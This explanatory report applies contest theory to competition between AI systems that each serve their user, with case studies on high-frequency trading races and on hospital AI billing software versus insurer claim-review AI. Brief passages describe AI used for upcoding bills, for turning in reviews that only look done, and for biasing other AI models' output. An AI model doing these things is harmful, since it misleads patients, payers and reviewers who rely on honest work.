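# How competition between AI users can waste value, even when each AI serves its user

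## How competition can waste value when every AI does what its user wants

AI safety research is mostly about whether an AI system will do what its developers and users want. But even if several people or organisations with opposed interests each have a capable system that serves them faithfully, competition between them can use up much of what they are competing for, leaving all of them worse off than they could have been. Economists explained the basic reason decades ago in studies of lawsuits, lobbying and other struggles over a prize, and their model applies to AI with little change.

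Two equally good building firms want the same contract, which would bring either of them a profit of $100,000 before bidding costs. Each has an AI system that researches the client, drafts the bid and spends the firm's money only where the spending pays for itself. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on the two bids. If one firm spends $25,000, the other does best by spending $25,000 too. It then wins half the time and comes out $25,000 ahead on average. Spending $10,000 would leave it about $18,600 ahead, and spending $40,000 about $21,500. So each system recommends $25,000, and each recommendation is correct. Yet the firms have spent $50,000 between them, and each has only an even chance of winning. If the client had limited bids to a single page, which would cost almost nothing to prepare, the odds would have been the same and each firm could have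 expected to come out about $50,000 ahead.

A clever system might advise its user to propose a truce. But if the firms agree to spend $1,000 each, a firm that secretly spends $9,000 has a 90% chance of winning and an expected profit of $81,000, compared with $49,000 if it keeps its word. A system that aims only to maximize its user's profit will therefore recommend spending the $9,000, unless a contract, the firm's reputation or one of the user's own rules holds the firm to its promise. Making the system more loyal to its user doesn't solve this problem, and making it more intelligent helps only if that enables the firms to make promises they can check.

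The two firms are in a *multipolar* situation, meaning that several actors have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Both firms use *user-aligned AI*, which is AI that does what its own user or owner wants, regardless of the effect on others. People often use "aligned" to mean that a system is good for humanity, but the term doesn't imply that here. A *contest* is a situation in which actors spend effort to win a prize that not all of them can have, and a *race* is a contest in which the prize goes to whoever is first or furthest ahead. The firms are in a contest but not quite a race, since the one that spends less still has a chance. *Waste* is value that competition used up and that some reachable arrangement would have kept. A page limit is reachable, but a world in which nobody wants the contract is not, so it can't serve as the comparison. Competition is a *negative-sum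 dynamic* when it leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would.

### The standard model of a contest

The rule that a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes any contest by its contestants, the effort each chooses before the award, the prize, the cost of effort, and a "contest success function" that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. The textbook *An Introduction to Contests* explains that the same function can describe a prize that contestants divide, giving their shares instead of probabilities. The same mathematics therefore applies to competition for market share and competition for a single contract.

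Let n contestants compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Contestant i spends x, and everyone together spends X. Contestant i can then expect

(x/X) · V − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the contestant's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². It is worth spending as long as this gain, multiplied by V, exceeds the dollar, so the contestant stops where V(X − x)/X² = 1. Since the contestants are all alike, they all spend the same amount, and X = nx. Putting that into the condition gives

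x = V(n − 1)/n² for each contestant, and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone. Each contestant keeps V/n² on average. If all had spent nothing and drawn lots, each would have kept V/n. With a prize of 100 (thousand dollars, in the builders' case), the figures are these:

| Contestants | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain of each | Expected gain of each if nobody spends |
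|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

As more contestants compete for a prize, each spends less, but together they waste more. With ten contestants, each spends only about a third of what each of two would, yet their combined spending uses up nine tenths of the prize's value. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) proves that in every Tullock contest, each added contestant lowers everyone's expected payoff.

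Economists call this loss "rent dissipation", where the rent is the prize. In the table, contestants use up nearly all of the prize only when there are many of them. This long puzzled economists, because real lobbying often involves only a handful of players. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) offers an explanation. If contestants move one after another, a few are enough to use up almost the whole prize. With only two contestants, moving in turn rather than at the same time makes no difference.

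### What AI changes

If AI makes effort cheaper for every contestant, total spending stays the same in this model. When a unit of effort costs c, Corchón shows that each contestant exerts V(n − 1)/(n²c) units in equilibrium, so total spending is V(n − 1)/n, which doesn't depend on c. If AI halves everyone's cost per unit, everyone exerts twice as much effort. Each of the two builders now produces 50 units of bid instead of 25, still pays $25,000, and still wins half the time. Only relative effort affects the odds, so doubling both bids leaves them unchanged.

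The client does end up with twice as much to read, a burden the contestants don't take into account. AI may also change how readers behave. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) applies contest theory to peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. AI makes it easier for authors to polish a paper and for reviewers to turn in something that looks like a review without doing the work. How much authors gain from polishing then depends on what reviewers do, and an editor has to consider both how well the process sorts good papers from bad and how much effort authors use up.

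Suppose next that only one builder gets the new system. Under Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants, the firm with halved costs now wins two times in three, and its expected gain rises from $25,000 to about $44,400, while its rival's falls to about $11,100. The rival will then buy the same system, which brings its expected gain back to $25,000, ignoring the system's price. Now suppose the system costs $10,000. Each firm is still better off buying, whatever the other does. If the other has not bought, buying yields $34,400 instead of $25,000, and if the other has, it yields $15,000 instead of $11,100. So both buy, and each ends up with $15,000, compared with $25,000 if neither had AI.

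Either builder would now lose out if it gave up its system while the other kept one (unilateral exit). If both dropped their systems on the same day (collective exit), they would lose nothing and save their fees. A technology that nobody needs can therefore trap an actor in a race. The builders' situation is not *dependence on AI*, which in this report means a state in which society could not stop using AI without serious loss of things it needs.

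The finding that cheaper effort leaves total spending unchanged holds in Tullock's model but not in every model of a contest. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) uses a model in which luck adds noise to each contestant's effort and the cost of effort rises with its square, so that effort e costs Ae². Equilibrium spending is then inversely proportional to A, so halving A doubles total spending, because contestants increase their effort by more than enough to offset the saving. The fraction of the prize they spend also depends on the size of the prize, unlike in Tullock's version with constant costs. Whether cheap AI leaves total spending unchanged or raises it is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between contests.

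AI can also change how sharply the outcome responds to effort. In the general form of Tullock's model a contestant's chance is its share of efforts raised to a power r. With r = 1, a contestant who spends twice as much as a single rival wins two times in three. With r = 2, four times in five. At equal spending an extra dollar moves the odds r times as far as before, so contestants push their spending up until it is r times as high, and the total becomes

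rV(n − 1)/n.

For two contestants and a prize of 100, total spending is 50 when r is 1, 75 when r is 1.5 and 100 when r is 2. The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and about 1.11 for ten. At that limit, total spending equals the prize. Above it, anyone who followed the formula would expect to lose money and would do better to stay out.

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that when r exceeds 2 for every contestant, no stable set of fixed spending levels exists. A contestant would gain by staying in only if it supplied more than half of the total effective effort, and two contestants cannot both do that. A lone contestant would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the others would then gain by returning. Contestants therefore vary their spending unpredictably. *From Monopoly to Competition* cites an earlier result that in every Tullock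 contest with an exponent of 2 or more, this spending uses up the whole prize on average. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes a pure race in which the contestant with the highest effort takes the whole prize and the losers get none of their money back.

AI could raise or lower r. Software that scores thousands of entries on fine differences would raise it, as would markets where a fast machine always beats a slightly slower one. But if AI makes all the entries look equally good, the judge may choose more or less at random, which lowers r. With two contestants and r at one half, total spending drops to 25. The judge also learns less from the entries, which is a separate loss.

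AI may well also increase the number of contestants. In Corchón's model, people choose between entering a contest and doing productive work, and they keep entering until they expect to gain no more from the contest than from the work. In the simple case where r is 1 and the prize is 100, two people enter if productive work would bring them 25 each, and ten enter if it would bring them 1 each. An AI system that prepares an entry while its user does other things reduces the work its user gives up to compete, so more people enter. With ten entrants, they spend 90 in total on the contest and forgo work worth 10, which together equal the prize, so society gains nothing from awarding it.

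AI may shrink some contests. Economists use "rent-seeking" for effort that goes into capturing wealth instead of creating it, and one old form is withholding information that others lack. *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (2025) models a generative AI that spreads information more widely and so lowers the return on hoarding it. The same technology makes it easier to send false signals, sway public opinion or bias the output of other AI models, and in the model these new methods can cancel or outweigh the gain. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so one can't infer from better tools alone whether rent-seeking will rise or fall.

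### When a contest is not waste

The effort spent on these contests often does some good, though the examples so far have assumed it does none. If the builders spend their money on better designs, the client benefits. Suppose each dollar spent on bids gives the client 50 cents' worth of useful design work. Then $25,000 of the $50,000 that the builders spend comes back as value to the client, and the other $25,000 is wasted. If each dollar instead gives the client $1.20 worth of design work, the contest creates more value than it consumes, and a truce between the builders would waste value.

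Whether a contest wastes value depends on how it affects outsiders as well as the contestants. Two shops that cut prices against each other may both wish they could stop, but their customers are better off, and an agreement to stop would be a cartel. The same is true of two AI companies that undercut each other on price. Corchón separates wasteful contests from useful ones by what a planner who cared about everybody's welfare would do. The planner would stop a fight over who gets a monopoly, but might subsidise a contest in research and development.

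A contest can also help the prize go to the firm that values it more. Suppose the contract is worth $300,000 to one firm, which has idle crews nearby, and $100,000 to the other. In equilibrium, the first firm spends more and wins three times in four. Its expected gain after spending is about $169,000, compared with $150,000 from a coin toss. In general, Corchón shows that the contestant who values the prize more prefers the contest to a coin toss when the prize is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to it as to its rival. A page limit that makes the award random would therefore leave the first firm worse off.

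That doesn't make the contest efficient. The two firms still spend $75,000, and the second firm's expected gain is about $6,000. If the first firm took the contract outright and paid the second $20,000, both would be better off. They may not be able to make that deal, though, since paying a rival not to bid is illegal in many places. There is good reason for this, because a client with only one real bidder pays more. To judge whether a contest is wasteful, one has to name the alternative and count everyone affected, since either can change the answer.

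### Races that everyone would stop, and races that suit somebody

The best-known popular account of such traps is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander borrows the name of the god Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg for the force that seems to run a system that everyone inside it hates. In one of his fourteen examples, families compete for houses near good schools. Once every family has sent a second parent out to work, they all live in the houses they would have had anyway, with less time at home. In another, rats arrive on an island full of food and have time for art until their numbers grow and food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and its descendants crowd out the others until no rat makes art.

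Alexander finds one pattern in all fourteen examples. Competitors for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else of value. Those who take the chance displace those who don't. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing sacrificed is gone. He names four restraints on this process: spare resources, physical limits (exhausted workers produce less), the rewards that markets and elections give to those who satisfy people, and coordination. He argues that technology weakens these restraints. Machines don't tire, and a firm that needs neither human workers nor human customers has little reason to please either. A community that coordinates to protect what it values still has to survive competition from outside. He hopes for a single superintelligent AI, committed to human values and strong enough to end multipolar competition for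 good.

The essay relies on examples and contains no measurements, and some of the examples are weaker than others. Several readers criticized its claim that a monarch is the one figure outside all competition. They pointed out that a king who needs his generals and officials to stay in power is competing every day.

In a public talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, raised a different complaint, that the essay does not adequately separate two problems that call for different remedies. One is the negative-sum dynamic, in which all the participants would prefer some available alternative. For example, two countries in an arms race would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. The remedy is coordination, which may be hard to arrange, but none of the participants wants it to fail. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic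 about this problem, partly because better technology may help the parties make commitments that others can trust.

Good values may also lose even where nothing is wasted. An actor that refuses to lie is at a disadvantage against one that lies freely, and an actor that has to protect frail human beings is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In the extreme case, the rival wants only to grow, so it has no reason to accept a deal that would slow its growth. In Carlsmith's terms, these are failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that actors with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so suffer no lasting disadvantage.

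Alexander's examples differ in who would sign an agreement to stop. The families near the good schools would all sign. On the island, the rats that loved art would have signed, but by the end they have no descendants, and the remaining foragers don't miss the art. Selection can remove the participants who would have objected, while those who lose in a negative-sum dynamic are still there to regret it. This is how competition leads to value erosion, the gradual loss of things worth having because those who give them up outcompete those who keep them. The forum post *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* lists value erosion among the ways AI could leave humanity stuck far short of its potential.

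Suppose one of the two builders forbids its AI system to exaggerate, and a dollar spent on an exaggerated bid sways the client three times as much as a dollar spent on an honest one. Corchón proves that two contestants with equal costs who value the prize equally will still spend equal amounts, which here is $18,750 each. The honest firm wins one time in four and has an expected profit of $6,250, while its rival's is $56,250. Total spending falls from $50,000 to $37,500, so less is wasted by this measure, but of the two firms, only the one that exaggerates is better off.

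That firm would turn down a coin toss, which is worth only $50,000 to it. But it would accept an enforceable deal that gave it $70,000 of the profit and the honest firm $30,000, and so would the honest firm. This deal would save everything the two firms would have wasted on competing, but it would leave the honest firm at almost the same disadvantage for being honest. To restore even odds, someone with authority over both firms would have to act against the wishes of one of them. The client could do this with a page limit or a penalty for false claims.

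Carlsmith considers the same remedy on a larger scale for disadvantaged values, which is to prevent some competitors from arising or to limit how far they can grow. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but he also finds it frightening, because a power able to hold competitors down could become a tyranny or stop a society from changing. When an audience member pressed him, he conceded that his argument is easy to make in one respect, because he can show that good values can lose by picking, from all imaginable value systems, one that would beat them, and actual competition may never produce that rival.

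## Trading firms racing for microseconds

Some of the best measurements of a race between automated systems come from stock exchanges, where trading firms compete to be a few millionths of a second faster than one another. Each firm's software does what the firm wants, but other investors pay for the race through slightly worse prices, and the firms spend part of what they earn from it on equipment to stay fast.

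The race starts with a *market maker*, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a share all day and earns the difference between its two prices, the *bid-ask spread*. Suppose it offers to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01 on exchange B. A wave of buying on exchange A lifts the price there to £10.05. The news takes a fraction of a millisecond to reach exchange B, and until the market maker withdraws its old offer, anyone can buy shares from it at £10.01 each that are now worth £10.05. Someone who buys 1,000 shares gains £40 at the market maker's expense.

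The market maker's software sends a message to cancel the offer as soon as it detects the change, while other firms' software sends orders to buy. Exchange B handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the £40. Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, where latency is the time messages take to travel and computers take to react. A firm whose orders arrive ten microseconds (millionths of a second) before everyone else's wins every time. Once its rivals catch up, it wins no more often than before and has a more expensive network to pay for.

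Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the design of the exchanges causes the race. Even if every firm sees a price change at the same instant and has the same equipment, the exchange still has to process one message first, and its sender gets the money. A market maker racing five equally fast rivals has only a one-in-six chance of cancelling its outdated prices before a rival trades on them. It covers the resulting losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades with it pays more.

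Much of this trading is automated by fixed rules and involves little of what people now call AI. When the price of a future jumps in Chicago, a program buys related assets elsewhere at the old price, and some firms build such programs directly into hardware to save time. The programs clearly serve the firms that use them, but the competition between them still wastes value. A more intelligent program would still have to trade before its rivals to get the old price.

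### Measurements from the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so they show only the winners of each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange records that include the failed messages, such as orders and cancellations that came too late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the records, which contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

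The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The time window allowed for this averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average share of the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies. If messages arrived at random, two would fall within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day, so coincidence explains almost none of the races. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and by 79 on average. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside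 the exchange's computers. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day in the average share, but they accounted for about 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume.

Six firms won 82% of the races, and one of the same six was the first loser in 85%. Orders to buy or sell won about nine races in ten, and cancellations won the rest. Participants outside the top six had posted 58%, by value, of the offers that traded in races, which means a large share of the money went from slower participants to the fastest.

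The average race was worth only about £2. Race profits came to roughly 0.5 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of the value traded outside races, or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues accept that ordinary households can ignore a charge of this size, but it adds up for large investors. They calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%. This cost is what investors pay, through the spread, to be able to trade immediately. The 17% figure comes from a model in which competition makes market makers pass their savings on, and nobody has observed the reduction.

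The researchers estimate that firms in these races compete for about £60 million a year in the British stock market and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending largely on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. The estimated cut in the cost of liquidity is equally sensitive to this window, ranging from 7% at 50 microseconds to 42% at three milliseconds.

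The global figure also assumes that race profits elsewhere relate to trading volume in about the same way as they did in London in the autumn of 2015. It leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where similar races occur. The counts of races in London are therefore more reliable than the $5 billion estimate.

### The prize and the waste

Most of the $5 billion that firms compete for is a transfer. When a fast firm buys a share for £10.01 that is now worth £10.05, it gains what the market maker loses, and society as a whole is no poorer. The waste is what firms spend to trade first. They pay for microwave links between trading centres, undersea cables, sites next to exchanges and even on their roofs, and skilled engineers who could be doing something else. In 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia.

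Some of this spending is itself a transfer. If an exchange charges more for space beside its computers than the space costs to provide, the difference is the exchange's profit. But wider spreads discourage some trades that would have benefited both sides, and no one records that loss.

Spending on speed can use up the whole prize. Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of £60 million a year, so each makes £30 million. A faster link then becomes available for £10 million a year. If only one firm rents it, that firm wins every race and makes £50 million, while its rival makes nothing. If both rent it, they share the prize again and make £20 million each. Each firm is therefore better off renting, whatever the other does. Then a second, still faster link appears for another £10 million a year, and later a third on the same terms. Once both firms rent all three, each spends its entire £30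 million share on links.

| Links each firm rents | Spending by both firms (£ million a year) | Profit of each firm | Cost to other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

After three rounds, the firms have together spent as much as the prize is worth, and each still wins half the races. Both would lose money in a fourth round, so one of them would do better to leave the business.

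Other traders pay £60 million in every row of the table because more competition for speed does not reduce the amount the firms are competing for. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes the same pattern in real markets, where competition among high-frequency traders raised the speed needed to win but did not remove the profits.

Aquilina and colleagues measured the prize but not the cost of winning it, so it is unknown how far real firms have moved down this table. They believe a few trading firms and other parties to the race still make large profits, which would mean the waste is smaller than the prize. Firms that spend more than they win don't last, so over time the prize is a rough ceiling on what the racers spend.

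*Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, cites an options market maker that says it spends at least $10 million a year just to lose less often to faster traders. Another, Volant Trading, said the rising cost of keeping up had forced it out of the business.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges stop handling orders one by one. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at a single price. In an earlier draft (2013), they suggested an interval of one second.

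If the price on exchange A jumps to £10.05 halfway through such an interval, the market maker on exchange B has 50,000 microseconds to cancel its old offer, which is plenty. If it fails to cancel, its 1,000 shares go into the auction, where arriving first no longer helps. Five firms want the shares, and each would make money at any price below £10.05. Because the bids are sealed, a firm has to bid close to £10.05 to have a chance. The market maker therefore sells its shares for about what they are worth, and firms gain almost nothing by being faster.

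A faster firm still has an edge when news breaks so late in the interval that its order makes the batch and its rival's doesn't. *Libra* (2019), which proposes a different way to match orders fairly, gives the chance that both orders land in the same batch as

(L − d)/L,

where L is the length of the interval and d is how far the slower firm lags behind. With a lag of 10 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, the chance is 99.99%, so the lead matters for one price change in 10,000. If the lag is one millisecond and the interval only two, the lead matters half the time. The interval has to be long compared with the gaps between the firms.

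Longer intervals, however, delay both trades and price changes. Aldridge (2026) objects in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that no trade can happen between auctions, so no new price can form. News that arrives just after one auction can't affect the price until the next. In Aldridge's simulations, batch auctions serve traders less well than ordinary exchanges, partly because traders in a hurry wait half an interval on average. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that wait is a twentieth of a second, which would matter to few investors.

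The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions for years, holding them every five seconds by 2014, and switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It noted that other major markets traded continuously and said it expected greater efficiency and transparency. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that after the switch, the volume of shares on offer more than doubled and spreads fell. The firm is a leading high-frequency trader, so it has a financial interest in the findings.

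Aldridge cites 2026 work by Lee and colleagues that also found better liquidity and more accurate prices after the switch, mainly in small and medium-sized companies. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Other research on the same switch supports batches. Even if the findings agreed, they would be weak evidence about the proposal by Budish and his colleagues, because Taiwan's intervals were fifty times as long.

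European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these aren't a good test either, because according to Aldridge, the European markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their price from other markets. *Minimalist Market Design* notes that major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, though interest continues elsewhere. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) points to OneChronos, a newer trading system built around auctions, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models batches one second apart on the Ethereum blockchain.

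### Delays in place of batches

American regulators have accepted a different remedy. The Investors Exchange, or IEX, sends all incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The price information that IEX receives from other exchanges skips the coil. When this information suggests that a price is about to move, IEX's software can cancel or update market makers' old offers, often before a fast trader's order leaves the coil. Market makers who use this service no longer need to react faster than those traders themselves.

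The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let IEX start trading shares with the delay in 2016, and in September 2025 it approved a similar design for options. Options may be especially exposed to latency arbitrage, because a change in one share's price can make hundreds or thousands of option prices outdated. Citadel Securities challenged the approval, arguing among other things that the SEC had no measurements showing that latency arbitrage exists in options markets. Citadel lost the challenge in May 2026.

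Rosenbaum answered that the law doesn't require such measurements, and that letters from five market makers and the SEC's own experience were enough evidence. The court had to accept any reasonable finding, so its ruling doesn't show how large the problem is in options. The market makers who wrote those letters also had something to gain. According to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, the SEC acknowledged that the design benefits some market makers over other participants.

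Delays that apply to only one side have met more resistance. Markets Media's *Everything Slow Is New Again* describes a plan by the exchange company Cboe to add a four-millisecond delay to orders that accept an existing offer, while letting market makers change their offers immediately. The SEC rejected it in 2020. Markets Media also reported that fast trading firms disagreed about a one-sided delay proposed by the Chicago Stock Exchange, which Hudson River opposed and Virtu supported.

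### Whether markets need the last microsecond

The London data are from 2015, and there is little public evidence on how machine learning has changed the race since then. Aldridge treats agents built on language models as a separate wave of automation. These agents search for goods, negotiate and pay, tasks that take far longer than a few microseconds.

Machine learning could still matter in fast trading, because the signals that set off a race are not always reliable. In about a fifth of the London races, the trade was showing a loss one second later. A program that predicted prices better could skip some of those races. But extra calculation takes time, and if every leading firm had the same forecasts, none would gain an advantage. Better forecasts might still make prices more accurate, which a lead of ten microseconds can hardly do.

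Trading became much cheaper as electronic exchanges replaced trading floors, and going back to floors would be costly. But Aquilina and colleagues point out that costs seem to have fallen mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing for microseconds.

Some speed is useful to everyone. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update their offers sooner, and spreads widen only if news arrives often relative to ordinary traders. The model supports making exchanges faster for all their users, but it gives no reason to reward one firm for beating another by ten microseconds.

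If one firm gave up its fast links, it would lose nearly every race. If all the firms did, prices would adjust slightly later and hardly any investor would notice. IEX, an exchange that briefly delays orders, already handles about 3% of American share trading. The race therefore continues because exchanges serve whoever arrives first, rather than because of dependence on AI or a need for faster trading. Exchanges could change this rule, but they also sell fast connections and data feeds to the firms in the race.

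## Hospitals and insurers using AI against each other over bills

American hospitals use AI to find diagnoses that raise a patient's bill, and health insurers use it to find reasons to pay less. As with the trading firms, each side's software does what its owner wants. Much of the disputed money passes from one side to the other, but the dispute also takes up staff time, delays treatment and sometimes leaves patients without care they need. AI's part in this is harder to measure than the trading races in London, because most of the figures come from insurers, hospitals or companies that sell the software.

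### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed price for a stay, based on the patient's *diagnosis-related group*, or DRG, which combines the main reason for the stay with how severe the case is. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has three levels of severity. A secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after an operation, can move a stay up a level, because patients with complications usually need more care. Doctors' visits are also billed by level, and level 5 pays the most.

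Hospital staff called coders used to search medical records by hand for diagnoses to bill. Two kinds of AI now do much of this work. An *ambient scribe* listens as doctor and patient talk and writes the notes, often in more detail than a hurried doctor would. Coding software searches those notes and the laboratory results for more diagnoses to bill. Scribes also spare doctors tedious work, and *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, cites independent evidence that they reduce burnout. But it finds that vendors increasingly sell scribes as a way to raise revenue.

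Suppose an insurer pays $20,000 for an uncomplicated bowel operation and $30,000 for one with a complication. A blood test after the operation shows that the patient's haemoglobin is low. The surgeon orders a second test, the level recovers, and the patient goes home on time. A human coder might have missed the result, but the hospital's software finds it and suggests adding anaemia to the bill as a complication. A staff member approves, and the bill rises by $10,000. If the patient pays a tenth of the bill, her share rises by $1,000.

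The insurer's software then flags the claim because the patient had no transfusion and no extra days in hospital, and the insurer pays $20,000. The hospital's software drafts an appeal that cites both blood tests, and people on each side eventually read it. Suppose the argument costs each side $300. If the hospital wins, it gains $10,000 at the expense of the insurer and the patient, who otherwise keep that money. Either way, the two sides have spent $600 without changing the patient's care.

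The extra diagnosis may be legitimate, or it may be *upcoding*, which means billing for a more serious condition than the patient's case supports. If this patient was anaemic and the staff had to monitor her, the software has only made the record more accurate. The bill is the same either way, so the two sides can look at the same data and disagree.

### The insurers' evidence

The most detailed figures come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 34 insurance companies that cover about one in three Americans. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed three years of hospital claims, to March 2025, from member companies that cover about 62 million people. They counted a stay as complex if the bill listed a complication that raised its price. The share of stays that were complex rose from 46.8%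 to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it increased most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that increase to hospitals coding patients as more severely ill without a matching increase in care. Their main example is anaemia from blood loss in childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion. The table shows the share of maternity admissions with this anaemia and the share with a transfusion.

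| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnoses grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Diagnoses tripled in the first group while transfusions barely changed. Some of the rise may be catching up, because these hospitals began with half the others' rate. But reaching the others' 8.2% would account for only about half of the rise, and the rest took them well above that rate.

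The lack of transfusions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even in 2022, the first group gave at most one transfusion for every five diagnoses. In *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026), the hospital coding executive Keisha Downes objects that a transfusion is one possible treatment for anaemia, not the test of whether a patient has it. Under the coding rules, extra monitoring or a diagnostic procedure can justify recording the condition.

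One insurer checked the medical records at a hospital system where anaemia diagnoses had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the analysis, but it comes from an interested party and from one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so it doesn't show how common upcoding is elsewhere.

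The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's best-known dollar figures come from a companion page, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, not from the brief by Wennberg and colleagues. The page links about $663 million of inpatient spending to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. It presents both as possible effects and doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them. It also puts the cost of the extra anaemia diagnoses at $22 million in one year, while the brief gives the same amount for the whole study period.

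Insurance claims don't record whether a hospital used AI. Wennberg and colleagues inferred the link between AI and the increase from its timing and its concentration in certain hospitals and diagnoses. The Association also used public announcements to identify hospitals that had adopted AI, then found similar patterns at others. At one hospital, recorded complexity rose 6.7% after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in its state. This suggests that AI contributed, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single hospital and recorded severity was already rising under human coders. Wennberg and colleagues cite research that found such increases between 2012 and 2019.

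In September 2026 the Association published a second estimate that coding patients' conditions as more severe had cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* attributes $653 million of that to about 55,000 additional complex cases, at about $11,800 each. For bowel procedures, the hospitals with the fastest coding growth billed more cases as complex, but their use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations, and their patients' length of stay, were similar to or lower than at other hospitals.

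Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026) reports that hospitals with fast-growing coding diagnosed anaemia 38% more often than similar hospitals, but gave transfusions to only 16.9% of the patients they diagnosed, compared with 19.3% at the similar hospitals. The Association takes the lower rate as a sign that the patients weren't sicker. But if the similar hospitals diagnose 100 patients and give transfusions to 19, the hospitals with fast-growing coding diagnose 138 and give transfusions to 23. The lower rate could come from false diagnoses or from recording mild cases that hospitals used to miss.

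### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It first argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved out of hospital. The Association reports that the case-mix index, which measures the average severity of hospitals' cases, rose about 5% from 2019 to 2024.

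That index can't settle the dispute because it uses hospitals' own diagnosis codes, so upcoding would raise it too. Ageing is also a poor explanation for a sudden increase in anaemia among new mothers at particular hospitals, though it could explain some of the slower rise elsewhere.

The hospitals also argue that AI makes records more accurate, that changes to the coding rules have raised the number of severe diagnoses, and that staff have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code correctly. Better records may well explain much of the increase, especially at hospitals that started with low rates of severe diagnoses. Legal duties are a reason to expect some restraint, but they aren't evidence of how hospitals behave. The Association adds that insurers do the same thing when they profit from it. It cites a federal advisory commission's finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in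 overpayments in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers receive more public money for sicker members.

The claims data show that recorded severity rose faster than some expected treatments at a minority of hospitals, and that those hospitals received more money as a result. The data can't separate false diagnoses from real ones that hospitals used to miss, or show how much of the change AI caused. Independent clinicians could tell the two kinds of diagnosis apart by checking random samples of records from before and after hospitals adopted the software.

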